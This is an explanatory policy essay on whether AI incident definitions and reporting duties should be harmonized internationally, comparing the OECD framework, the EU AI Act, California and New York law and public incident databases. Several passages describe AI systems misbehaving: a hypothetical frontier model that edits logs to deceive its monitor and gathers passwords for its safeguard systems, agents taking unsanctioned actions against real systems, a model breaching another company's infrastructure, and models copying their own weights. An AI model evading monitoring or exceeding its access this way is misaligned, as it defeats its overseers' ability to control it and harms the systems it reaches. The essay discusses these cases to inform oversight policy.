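# Should AI incident definitions and reporting be harmonized internationally?

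## What the OECD framework standardizes and how legal definitions differ

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority or public database when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Airlines, hospitals and network operators have long had similar duties. AI reporting systems are newer and developed separately from one another. The European Union put reporting duties into its AI Act in 2024, American states have since written their own, and independent groups run public databases. Each defines an incident differently, so a company may have to report an event in one place but not in another.

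Governments could harmonize four parts of AI incident reporting. The definition determines which events count as AI incidents. The reporting threshold is the legal test for whether someone must report an event. The reporting format is the list of fields in the report, and the deadline is the time allowed for submitting it. Format and threshold are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over harmonization depends on distinguishing them. Two regulators can use an identical form and still receive reports on different events, because the form is used only after an event has met the threshold.

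The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has published a common framework that countries may adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the data each report should contain, so the framework mainly standardizes format. It takes its definitions from an earlier OECD paper, leaves thresholds to national law and sets no deadlines.

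### The OECD's definitions

That earlier paper began with a survey of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, found that most of them turn on harm, whether harm that has happened, harm that might happen, or both. They built their own terms on that split. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm of one of these kinds:

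- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, count as hazards.

The categories of harm are broad. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, disinformation and reputational damage to a person count as harms to rights, while reputational or financial damage to a company counts as harm to property. An incident can happen before deployment, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Incidents also include misuse, whether deliberate or not.

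Two governments can apply the OECD's shared definition correctly and still classify the same event differently. Countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure may classify harm to an election under that category, while others may classify it as harm to communities.

Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident, which requires more severe harm in each category (such as a death, or a disruption of infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible), and an AI disaster, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope. But they leave the judgment of seriousness to governments, because it depends so much on context that "each jurisdiction may define it differently". This concession is reasonable because the OECD cannot legislate, but it is a large one because the EU's reporting duties depend on whether an incident is serious.

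### From 88 criteria to 29

To design the reporting form, Perset and colleagues drew on four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, an OECD portal that gathers product recalls from 47 jurisdictions, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents and hazards from the news media. These yielded 88 candidate criteria. The team kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four resources, which the paper calls recurrent. They then added 19 complementary criteria for matters the ten had missed, such as who is submitting the report and how much harm the incident did, for a total of 29.

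The form kept nine of 14 candidate fields for basic facts about the incident, but only three of 15 about the AI model and one of ten about training data and inputs. It is therefore better at recording what happened than why. Perset and colleagues note that governments may want further guidelines to get information on causes from people with privileged access.

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

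1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system relates to it (as direct cause or contributing factor, for instance, or through a failure to act)
4. information about the submitter
5. supporting material
6. severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
7. the type of harm

The other 22 criteria are optional, and they include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organization that developed or deployed it. Making these four fields optional is odd, because an analyst would check them first to tell whether two reports describe the same event. If a developer reports a failure to an authority in one country, a customer reports it to an authority in another, and both skip these fields, the analyst has to rely on free text and attachments. The framework makes country optional even though it is one of the ten recurrent criteria and most of the existing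 resources already share it.

The short list of mandatory fields can be defended because Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, and a member of the public may not know whose model a chatbot uses. They also allow an authority to make more fields mandatory on its own form. A regulator that takes reports from companies has good reason to do this, since companies know what they released and when. But if each regulator adds different fields, the forms may diverge again.

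Governments may define seriousness differently, so two submitters can both tick "serious incident" in the severity field and mean different things. An analyst could compare the two reports field by field and still not know whether the events were equally serious.

The framework is voluntary and complements national reporting rules. It lets each government decide how to respond to a report, though the OECD urges countries to align early, arguing that aligning later would cost more. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the framework. They also planned to open the AI Incidents Monitor to outside submissions, partly to test the 29 criteria.

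In September 2025, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gave the OECD framework some official support by committing the EU's incident monitoring to align with it "wherever possible". This falls well short of adoption. The AI Act fixed the EU's definition and deadlines before the OECD published its form, and guidance cannot change them.

### The EU's two duties

The AI Act uses its own term, "serious incident", in two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and most of these reports go to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models of the kind behind chatbots, and these reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

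The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's because Perset and Aranda worked partly from the draft Act. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the OECD's definition, it does not include harm to communities.

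If an AI system causes a blackout and an operator repairs it by evening, the blackout is an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Under the AI Act, it is a serious incident only if something cannot readily be repaired or if the blackout also caused one of the other harms the Act lists. The European Commission gives contaminated water, destroyed specialist equipment and permanently lost patient records as signs of irreversibility. The OECD also counts all misuse, while the Commission's draft guidance covers only "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. The Act does not require reports of near misses, which lead to none of the listed harms.

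Infringements of fundamental rights are the hardest category to define. The Act does not apply the word "serious" to them, so read literally, it covers any infringement. Under the Commission's narrower draft interpretation, only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter on a large scale would be reportable. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. But its explanation of indirect causation uses the example of one person refused a loan because of a faulty credit score. The two passages suggest different answers to whether that single refusal is reportable.

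The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report first. Providers of medical devices report only rights infringements under Article 73.

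In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, redirected some Article 73 reports to the AI Office. This applies to reports from providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and from providers whose system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then passes the information to a national authority.

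The same amending regulation makes it less clear when Article 73 applies. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and the amendment did not change that article. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their providers' obligations. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules start, Article 73 in practice has no high-risk systems to apply to. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page of Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the later dates for the reporting duty too.

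Coverage will probably stay patchy for some time after that, because the Act will reach most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, writing after the amendment, still lists it as a draft.

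Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to a consolidated text of *Article 113*. It requires providers to report relevant information on serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has already disclosed one prominent case to the AI Office, the July 2026 incident in which its models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

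### State laws and public databases

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is concerned with a much smaller set of events. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
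- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon. This bar is high enough that copying a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if the thief has so far done nothing with them. Only the deception clause requires a report before anyone has been harmed, and in that respect the law goes further than the EU's definition. The law leaves out discrimination and other rights harms, which are awkward to combine with catastrophic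 risk in a single definition.

Developers in California have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same term, and later amendments brought its text close to California's. It gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The two states now have nearly the same definition and threshold but different deadlines, which is almost the reverse of what the OECD offers. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

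The public databases have no legal force, so they need a rule for what to include rather than a legal threshold. The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and its editors review each submission. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is broader. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, and it covers automated systems that many people would not call AI. Both depend heavily on what journalists and others have already made public.

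| System | Harms covered | Near misses | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Yes, as hazards | Anyone | Authorities that adopt it; AI Incidents Monitor (planned in 2025) | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, irreversible infrastructure disruption, fundamental rights, serious harm to property or environment | No | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement |
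| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Same as Article 73 | No | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm | Only certain deception by a model | Frontier developers; the public may | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
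| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | Large frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Database | People, property, environment | Yes | Anyone | The database's editors | None |
| AIAAIC repository | Broad, including controversies | Yes | Anyone | The repository's editors | None |

The difference between a reporting format and a reporting threshold is clearest for near misses. The OECD's form can record them, since "hazard" is one of its severity grades, and the public databases accept them. If the AI Office adopted all 29 criteria, its form would have a place for near misses, but companies would have no new duty to report them.

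## The case for common definitions and reports

Political support for common AI incident reporting grew quickly in autumn 2026. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real systems, and calls on governments to coordinate standards and transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Two days later, at a high-level Security Council meeting, Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents as well as a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

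Supporters of common reporting make three arguments: countries can learn from each other's failures only if their reports are comparable, companies waste effort when they report one event under several sets of rules, and existing rules miss events that others would want to know about. Supporters do not necessarily want identical laws. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, listed incident reporting among the areas where countries need common ground, but said the point was "not to make every country regulate AI in the same way" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

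### Learning from failures in other countries

Developers release the same models in many countries, so a fault that harms a patient in Brazil in March could harm another in Japan in May. A Japanese hospital that had read the Brazilian report might prevent the second case. Perset and colleagues support the OECD framework partly because information about harms found elsewhere would help policymakers and organizations prevent similar incidents. The argument assumes that failures recur across borders, that people who receive a warning can act on it, and that reports from different places are similar enough to compare.

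The best-supported argument for common definitions and reports is that they would make incidents easier to compare. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the frameworks that regulators and independent groups use and found that these define, classify, monitor and report incidents inconsistently. This makes incidents harder to compare, which limits what anyone can learn from them. For example, a database that accepts near misses collects different events, and different facts about them, from one that requires actual harm. A researcher who merged the two could not tell whether a rise in medical errors reflected more errors or a looser rule for inclusion. Because the paper reviews frameworks, it better supports the claim that reports are hard to compare than the claim that comparable reports would prevent harm.

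Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments must eventually reconcile their definitions of AI incidents, because definitions fix legal obligations. They do not think taxonomies, the sets of categories used to sort incidents, need to be uniform. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, including one based on the harm an incident caused and another based on the technical reasons for the failure. Two people may reasonably classify the same incident differently, and both classifications can be useful for answering different questions.

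Countries with different legal obligations can still exchange incident reports, provided the reports contain the same basic facts. But if no reports arrive from one country, the other cannot tell whether no incidents occurred or nobody was required to report them. A common format would make individual reports easier to compare, but comparing totals would require a common reporting threshold, or at least a clear account of how the thresholds differ.

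Even with a common threshold, authorities could count incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from a single model across many people or deployments. Two authorities could both adopt the OECD's definition, yet one could record a faulty chatbot as a single incident while the other recorded a thousand. Governments that want to compare totals would also need to agree on a counting rule.

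A more serious objection is that a shared definition does not create an institution to receive and combine the reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that very little of what this requires exists. It covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most capable models, which excludes the United States and China. As of 30 July 2026, eight of the 20 had no provision for reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law.

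Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also signed the September call for shared reporting of serious incidents, although by Schwab and colleagues' count none of the three yet required anyone to report such incidents at home.

Most existing reporting provisions are incomplete. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting, and 19 state no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a rule in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

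None of the 20 has a body whose job is to combine reports from different companies, either. Under each rule, a single actor reports on what it controls, such as a provider on its own model or a bank on its own use of one. If several companies' models shared a flaw and each caused harm too minor to report, the flaw might be serious overall, but no authority would be responsible for noticing it.

A shared definition is still useful. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argue that legislators must settle what counts as a reportable event before they can write a workable reporting trigger. But learning from incidents also requires an institution with a mandate to read the reports and warn others. Bengio asked for both a definition and such an institution. The OECD has supplied a definition, but its AI Incidents Monitor cannot compel companies to report.

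### The cost of reporting one event several times

A company that operates in several markets may have to check the same event against several legal tests, fill in several forms and meet several deadlines. New York and California set different deadlines for nearly the same events, and deadlines elsewhere vary even more. Only six of the 27 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found set a specific deadline. The shortest is six hours, in two sets of guidelines from India's cybersecurity agency. Other provisions use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to future rules or do not mention one.

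Perset and colleagues warn that aligning these systems after governments have built them would be "costly and inefficient". This is plausible, because a government that changes course later has to amend its rules and databases, and companies have to change their procedures. But the claim is a prediction, and the executive summary where it appears does not estimate the cost, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to give up for alignment.

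The study of 20 jurisdictions suggests that the present burden on model developers is fairly small. If no sampled jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on providers in force, a developer's overlapping duties come mainly from the EU and a few American states. This also strengthens the OECD's argument about timing, because most governments have not yet built anything they would need to change. Brazil's legislature has spent more than three years considering a general AI bill with reporting provisions. South Korea was consulting on a draft notification for operators of high-performance AI when Schwab and colleagues wrote, and they thought it might close part of the gap in Korean reporting rules. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding obligations for providers. All four countries could still adopt common reporting fields relatively easily.

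Extra forms may not be a heavy burden for large developers. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can divide AI compliance by market, selling the same model everywhere and changing only the accompanying documents, which cost little compared with building the model. Incident reports are documents of this kind. Duplication probably matters more to small firms without compliance departments. It may also matter in the first days after a serious failure, when the engineers who can describe the fault are busy fixing it.

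A common AI form could add work for some companies. Several countries route AI reports through systems built for other purposes. South Korea's guidelines ask financial companies to use the existing system for financial incidents, and some of India's provisions use its channel for cyber incidents. A Korean bank would gain little from an international AI form if it had to complete both. Governments could avoid this problem by adding the common fields to existing forms, but reports would then be less uniform.

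One weakness of borrowed reporting systems is that their thresholds were written for other kinds of harm. Even a serious AI failure may trigger no report if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious transaction. Israel has dealt with this by adding AI-related triggers to an existing system. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file reports when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. This is cheaper than building a new system, and it keeps the AI cases retrievable for later comparison with cases abroad.

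Leading AI companies have supported common reporting, though mostly for safety reasons. At the Security Council meeting, Xinhua reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities with governments and infrastructure operators. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a notification system for AI incidents significant to global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, cited the July attack on his company and suggested making it mandatory to share full agent traces, which are detailed records of what an AI agent did.

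These proposals would impose very different duties. Amodei's would cover a narrow class of events and leave out many harms on the OECD's list, such as most cases of discrimination. Delangue's would require much more disclosure and would have given his own company information it needed. Companies generally benefit from lighter duties, and harmonization could lead to them if governments with different thresholds settled on the more lenient one. A common format carries less of this risk because each government can keep its own threshold.

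The G7's Hiroshima Process, a 2023 initiative on advanced AI, may offer a starting point. Schwab and colleagues note that it focuses on the most advanced systems, so the companies it addresses overlap with those covered by Article 55 of the EU AI Act. This overlap could make it easier for governments to agree on who should complete a common report, but they would still have to agree on which events require one.

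### Near misses and failures that users see

One argument for common reporting is that existing rules miss useful information that countries could collect together. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, made this case on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that governments get their knowledge of the most capable models' safety from the developers, but that businesses, public bodies and other users also encounter serious failures and near misses. These may not meet any legal reporting threshold, yet other users could learn from them.

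Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange that information, and find out what works before considering anything wider. Exchanges would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

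Some evidence suggests that developers miss failures that other people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that providers may be unable to detect diffuse harms and may depend on reports from the people affected. But users can typically see what a model did but not why, so their reports would be more useful for revealing failures than for explaining them.

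The gap is widest for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track them systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them in any of the 20 jurisdictions. They point to ten evaluation runs in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Cases like these may cause none of the harms listed in the EU AI Act, but anyone running similar tests would benefit from knowing about them.

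Two non-binding instruments in the study do cover harm that has not yet happened. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a near miss matters for reporting only if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the case for treating the model's systemic risk as acceptable. This leaves the decision to disclose with the company that has the most to lose from disclosure. South Korea's financial guidelines ask firms to report as soon as an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk may occur. This wording leaves less room for discretion, but the guidelines cover only one sector and set no penalty for failing to report.

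Wong's pilot would depend on people reporting without a legal duty to do so. India's AI governance guidelines suggest one possible approach, a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty. A separate Indian report on AI in finance recommends tolerance towards firms that disclose in good faith. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out penalties. The approach makes sense for near misses, where the aim is to learn and there is no victim to compensate, but it is harder to defend when a company could have prevented a death.

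The pilot would need common categories and a common format, but not a common legal threshold. Harmonizing thresholds could reduce coverage if governments could agree to cover only the most severe events.

Wong compared his proposal to international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents to improve safety standards. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, had already suggested in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets out aviation's agreed definitions. But states may file differences, formally notifying the organization that their own rules depart from the standard.

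The aviation example is therefore a better argument for a common default with declared exceptions than for strict uniformity. A similar system for AI incidents could let each country keep its own threshold if it told the others how that threshold differed from the shared definition. Analysts could then account for the difference when comparing reports.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An aircraft accident usually involves identifiable aircraft at a particular place and time, while a faulty model may fail in thousands of separate conversations before anyone connects the failures. Aviation also has a treaty and a permanent organization, both of which Wong's pilot would lack at the start.

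Finland and Norway responded cautiously with a joint statement that promised an expert-level process among interested countries to consider ways of improving AI safety and security. According to EconoTimes, they set no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

Both countries signed a broader statement less than two weeks later. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The signatories recognized the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include some near misses. However, they went only as far as exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

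*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and that the French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. The two governments' absence matters because companies in their countries build most of the leading models. Unless both governments join, a common classification would reach those companies only if they volunteered, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or had to report under another market's rules.

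## The case against a single definition

Most objections to a single definition concern the reporting threshold. A common threshold would determine which events companies must report and when the state can punish them for not reporting, and governments have reasons to decide those questions themselves. In several of their responses, supporters of harmonization give up the common threshold and keep only the common wording or form.

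### Definitions that depend on local law

One of the EU AI Act's four kinds of serious incident is an infringement of obligations "under Union law" that protect fundamental rights. Japan could not copy that clause as written, because it is not in the EU. Other parts of the definition also depend on EU legislation. The European Commission's draft guidance relies on the EU Charter for the meaning of fundamental rights, on a directive on essential services for the meaning of critical infrastructure, and on two more directives for guidance on serious environmental harm. A country that adopted the Act's wording would have to supply its own meaning for each of these terms.

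California's definition also depends on local law, including criminal law. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), one route to catastrophic risk is a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The statute excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, an exception few other countries would want to copy.

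Even within EU law, "incident" has several meanings. The Commission notes that medical device rules count malfunctions and some user errors as incidents, while cybersecurity rules count events that compromise data or network services. It says these definitions are tailored to each sector and does not apply them to the AI Act.

The OECD's definition refers to breaches of "applicable law", meaning whichever law governs the event. Every country can adopt those words unchanged, but the same event may then count as an incident in one country and not in another. Suppose a developer trains a model on copyrighted novels without permission. The training is an AI incident where copyright law forbids it, because the definition covers intellectual property rights, but probably not where the law makes an exception for machine learning. The definition also covers "violations of human rights", which depend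 less on national law, so the gravest abuses should count everywhere.

This is reasonable for a legal duty, since a company should not have to report a breach of a law that does not bind it. It is less useful for research, because an analyst comparing the two countries' totals would partly be comparing their copyright laws.

A definition also has to suit the purpose of the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It distinguishes systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies accountable, and finds that few do both because the two goals often require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine, for example, may not volunteer a report. A definition used for learning can be broad and a little vague,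 but one that carries a penalty has to be precise enough for a company to know when it applies. In California the maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

Supporters of harmonization can partly reply by pointing to aviation, where several reporting systems can contribute to one body of evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, and at least ten others contributed. But a single national agency could bring those reports together, and no international body does this for AI.

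### Discrimination and catastrophic risk

Governments also disagree about which harms matter most. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the disagreement.

In the first case, an employer uses an AI system to screen job applications. The system learned from the employer's past hiring, and for six months it ranks Black applicants below white applicants with the same qualifications. Thousands of people lose the chance of an interview, but nobody is physically injured.

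This is an AI incident under the OECD's definition because it violates human rights or breaches laws that protect fundamental or labour rights. It would be a serious incident in the EU once the high-risk rules for employment start to apply in December 2027. The Commission's draft gives a nearly identical example, and exclusion on this scale should meet its "large scale" test. The provider would have 15 days to report it. If the same fault harmed applicants in three member states at once, it could also be a widespread infringement, which would cut the deadline to two days.

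SB 53 would not require a report, even if the screening tool ran on a frontier model. Nobody has died or been injured, and discrimination is not among the ways the law says a model can cause catastrophic harm, however many people it affects. Other California laws forbid racial discrimination in hiring but do not classify it as a critical safety incident.

In the second case, a frontier model is doing software work inside the company that built it. It finds that a monitoring program flags some of its actions, so it edits the logs to look harmless to its supervisors. It then collects passwords for the systems that run its safeguards. An engineer notices and shuts the model down before it does any damage. The company was not running a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and it concludes that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

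Suppose an AI model engages in deception that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. California would require a report within 15 days, because the deception clause in SB 53 does not depend on injury. The OECD's definitions would classify the event as an AI hazard, since harm was plausible but did not occur. It would not be a serious incident under the EU AI Act, because it caused none of the four harms the Act lists.

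The case might still reach the AI Office under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice if the developer had signed the code and the deception met its test for near misses. The answer would also change if the model had copied its own weights out of the company. The EU's reporting template for general-purpose models treats that as a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal.

Of the two cases, the EU definition thus covers only the hiring case, and California's covers only the deception. A compromise limited to events that both definitions cover would leave out both cases.

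People who put rights first can point out that AI systems already cause discrimination. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists bias among the AI risks that have had real-world effects, but describes loss of human control as a matter of continuing inquiry and debate. Victims of discrimination are also badly placed to report it. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, whereas the companies that build and run the system can compare how it ranked everyone. The European Commission wants reports partly as an early warning of harmful patterns, which individuals can rarely see from their own cases.

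Rights groups also want a say in how incidents are defined. CADE, a civil-society project, argued in *EU opens consultation on AI incident reporting rules* (2025) that civil society had to take part if the rules were to address human rights and protect communities as well as companies and regulators. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, responded to the EU's consultation and published longer answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) because the form had an extremely short character limit. Such groups might have even less influence over a definition that governments negotiated among themselves.

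Rights harms are difficult to report because identifying them requires legal judgment. A provider may have only 15 days to decide whether its product broke the law, and its report could help someone sue. Requiring these reports could also give authorities more than they can use. The Commission justifies its large-scale test as a way to filter out reports that require no action from authorities.

People who put catastrophic risk first focus on what AI adds to existing dangers. The Assembly committee cites a state working group's advice to concentrate on risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies. The committee explains that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making one. By the same reasoning, employment discrimination is a lower priority than a model deceiving its developer.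 Employers discriminated long before AI, and courts have established ways of dealing with that, but they have little experience with deceptive models.

Timing also matters more for catastrophic risks. A report of discrimination can still lead to compensation, but one that arrives after a pandemic has begun comes too late to prevent it. The committee wanted the reporting system to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". In the State of California text, the legislature adds that the law should alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies.

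SB 53 only partly follows this reasoning. To address opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. The deception clause still works as an early warning, but it relies on the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he wrote that its narrow focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is close to the EU's reasoning about high-risk systems. He later signed SB 53, which still covers only the largest models.

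A country could accept both views and require reports of both cases. Supporters of harmonization can reply that countries can share a vocabulary without ranking these harms. The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard together cover the hiring case and the deception, and its reporting form records the type of harm and its severity. Each law could then state which of these categories require a report. But the OECD's definitions are too broad to serve as the reporting threshold themselves, because companies would then have to report damage to one person's reputation and every near miss.

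### What governments have said about sovereignty

The United States has objected most strongly to international control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. He did not single out incident reporting. His objection would clearly apply to a binding definition that an international body interpreted, but much less clearly to a voluntary form that each country can change.

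The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends developing the federal government's capacity to respond to incidents, though Wei and Heim believe this mostly concerns security incidents rather than harms to safety or rights.

China has supported some international cooperation while keeping its own national reporting rule. Its foreign ministry's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan supports global threat information sharing and emergency response mechanisms. The plan comes closer to incident reporting than the American statement does, but Wei and Heim caution that it is uncertain how China would implement it.

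China's August 2023 regulation of generative AI requires providers to give users a way to report problems, and providers must themselves report "illegal content" to the government. The second duty covers content that the law forbids a system to produce, whether or not it harms anyone. A country with stronger protection for speech could not adopt the same threshold without also adopting China's limits on speech. A definition based on harm might miss content that the Chinese authorities want companies to report.

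Agarwal and Nene, who work at government bodies in India, propose a more detailed national approach in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). They set out 30 standard fields for an incident database and add categories for telecommunications and energy networks, with examples such as base station failures and voltage fluctuations. They think general categories may miss what matters in these sectors. The proposal is not an Indian rule, and they hope a standard will also support a coordinated global response.

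The EU appears more willing to pursue common rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that Brussels was looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Like Kratsios's speech, the report concerns AI governance in general. Singapore has directly addressed incident reporting and wants common ground without identical regulation.

None of these positions rules out a voluntary common form. Governments can also copy each other's definitions without giving power to an international body, as New York did with its RAISE Act. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. New York then adopted California's definition. But the two states share a federal legal system and regulate many of the same companies, so this was far easier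 than an agreement between the United States and China would be.

### The risk of fixing a definition too early

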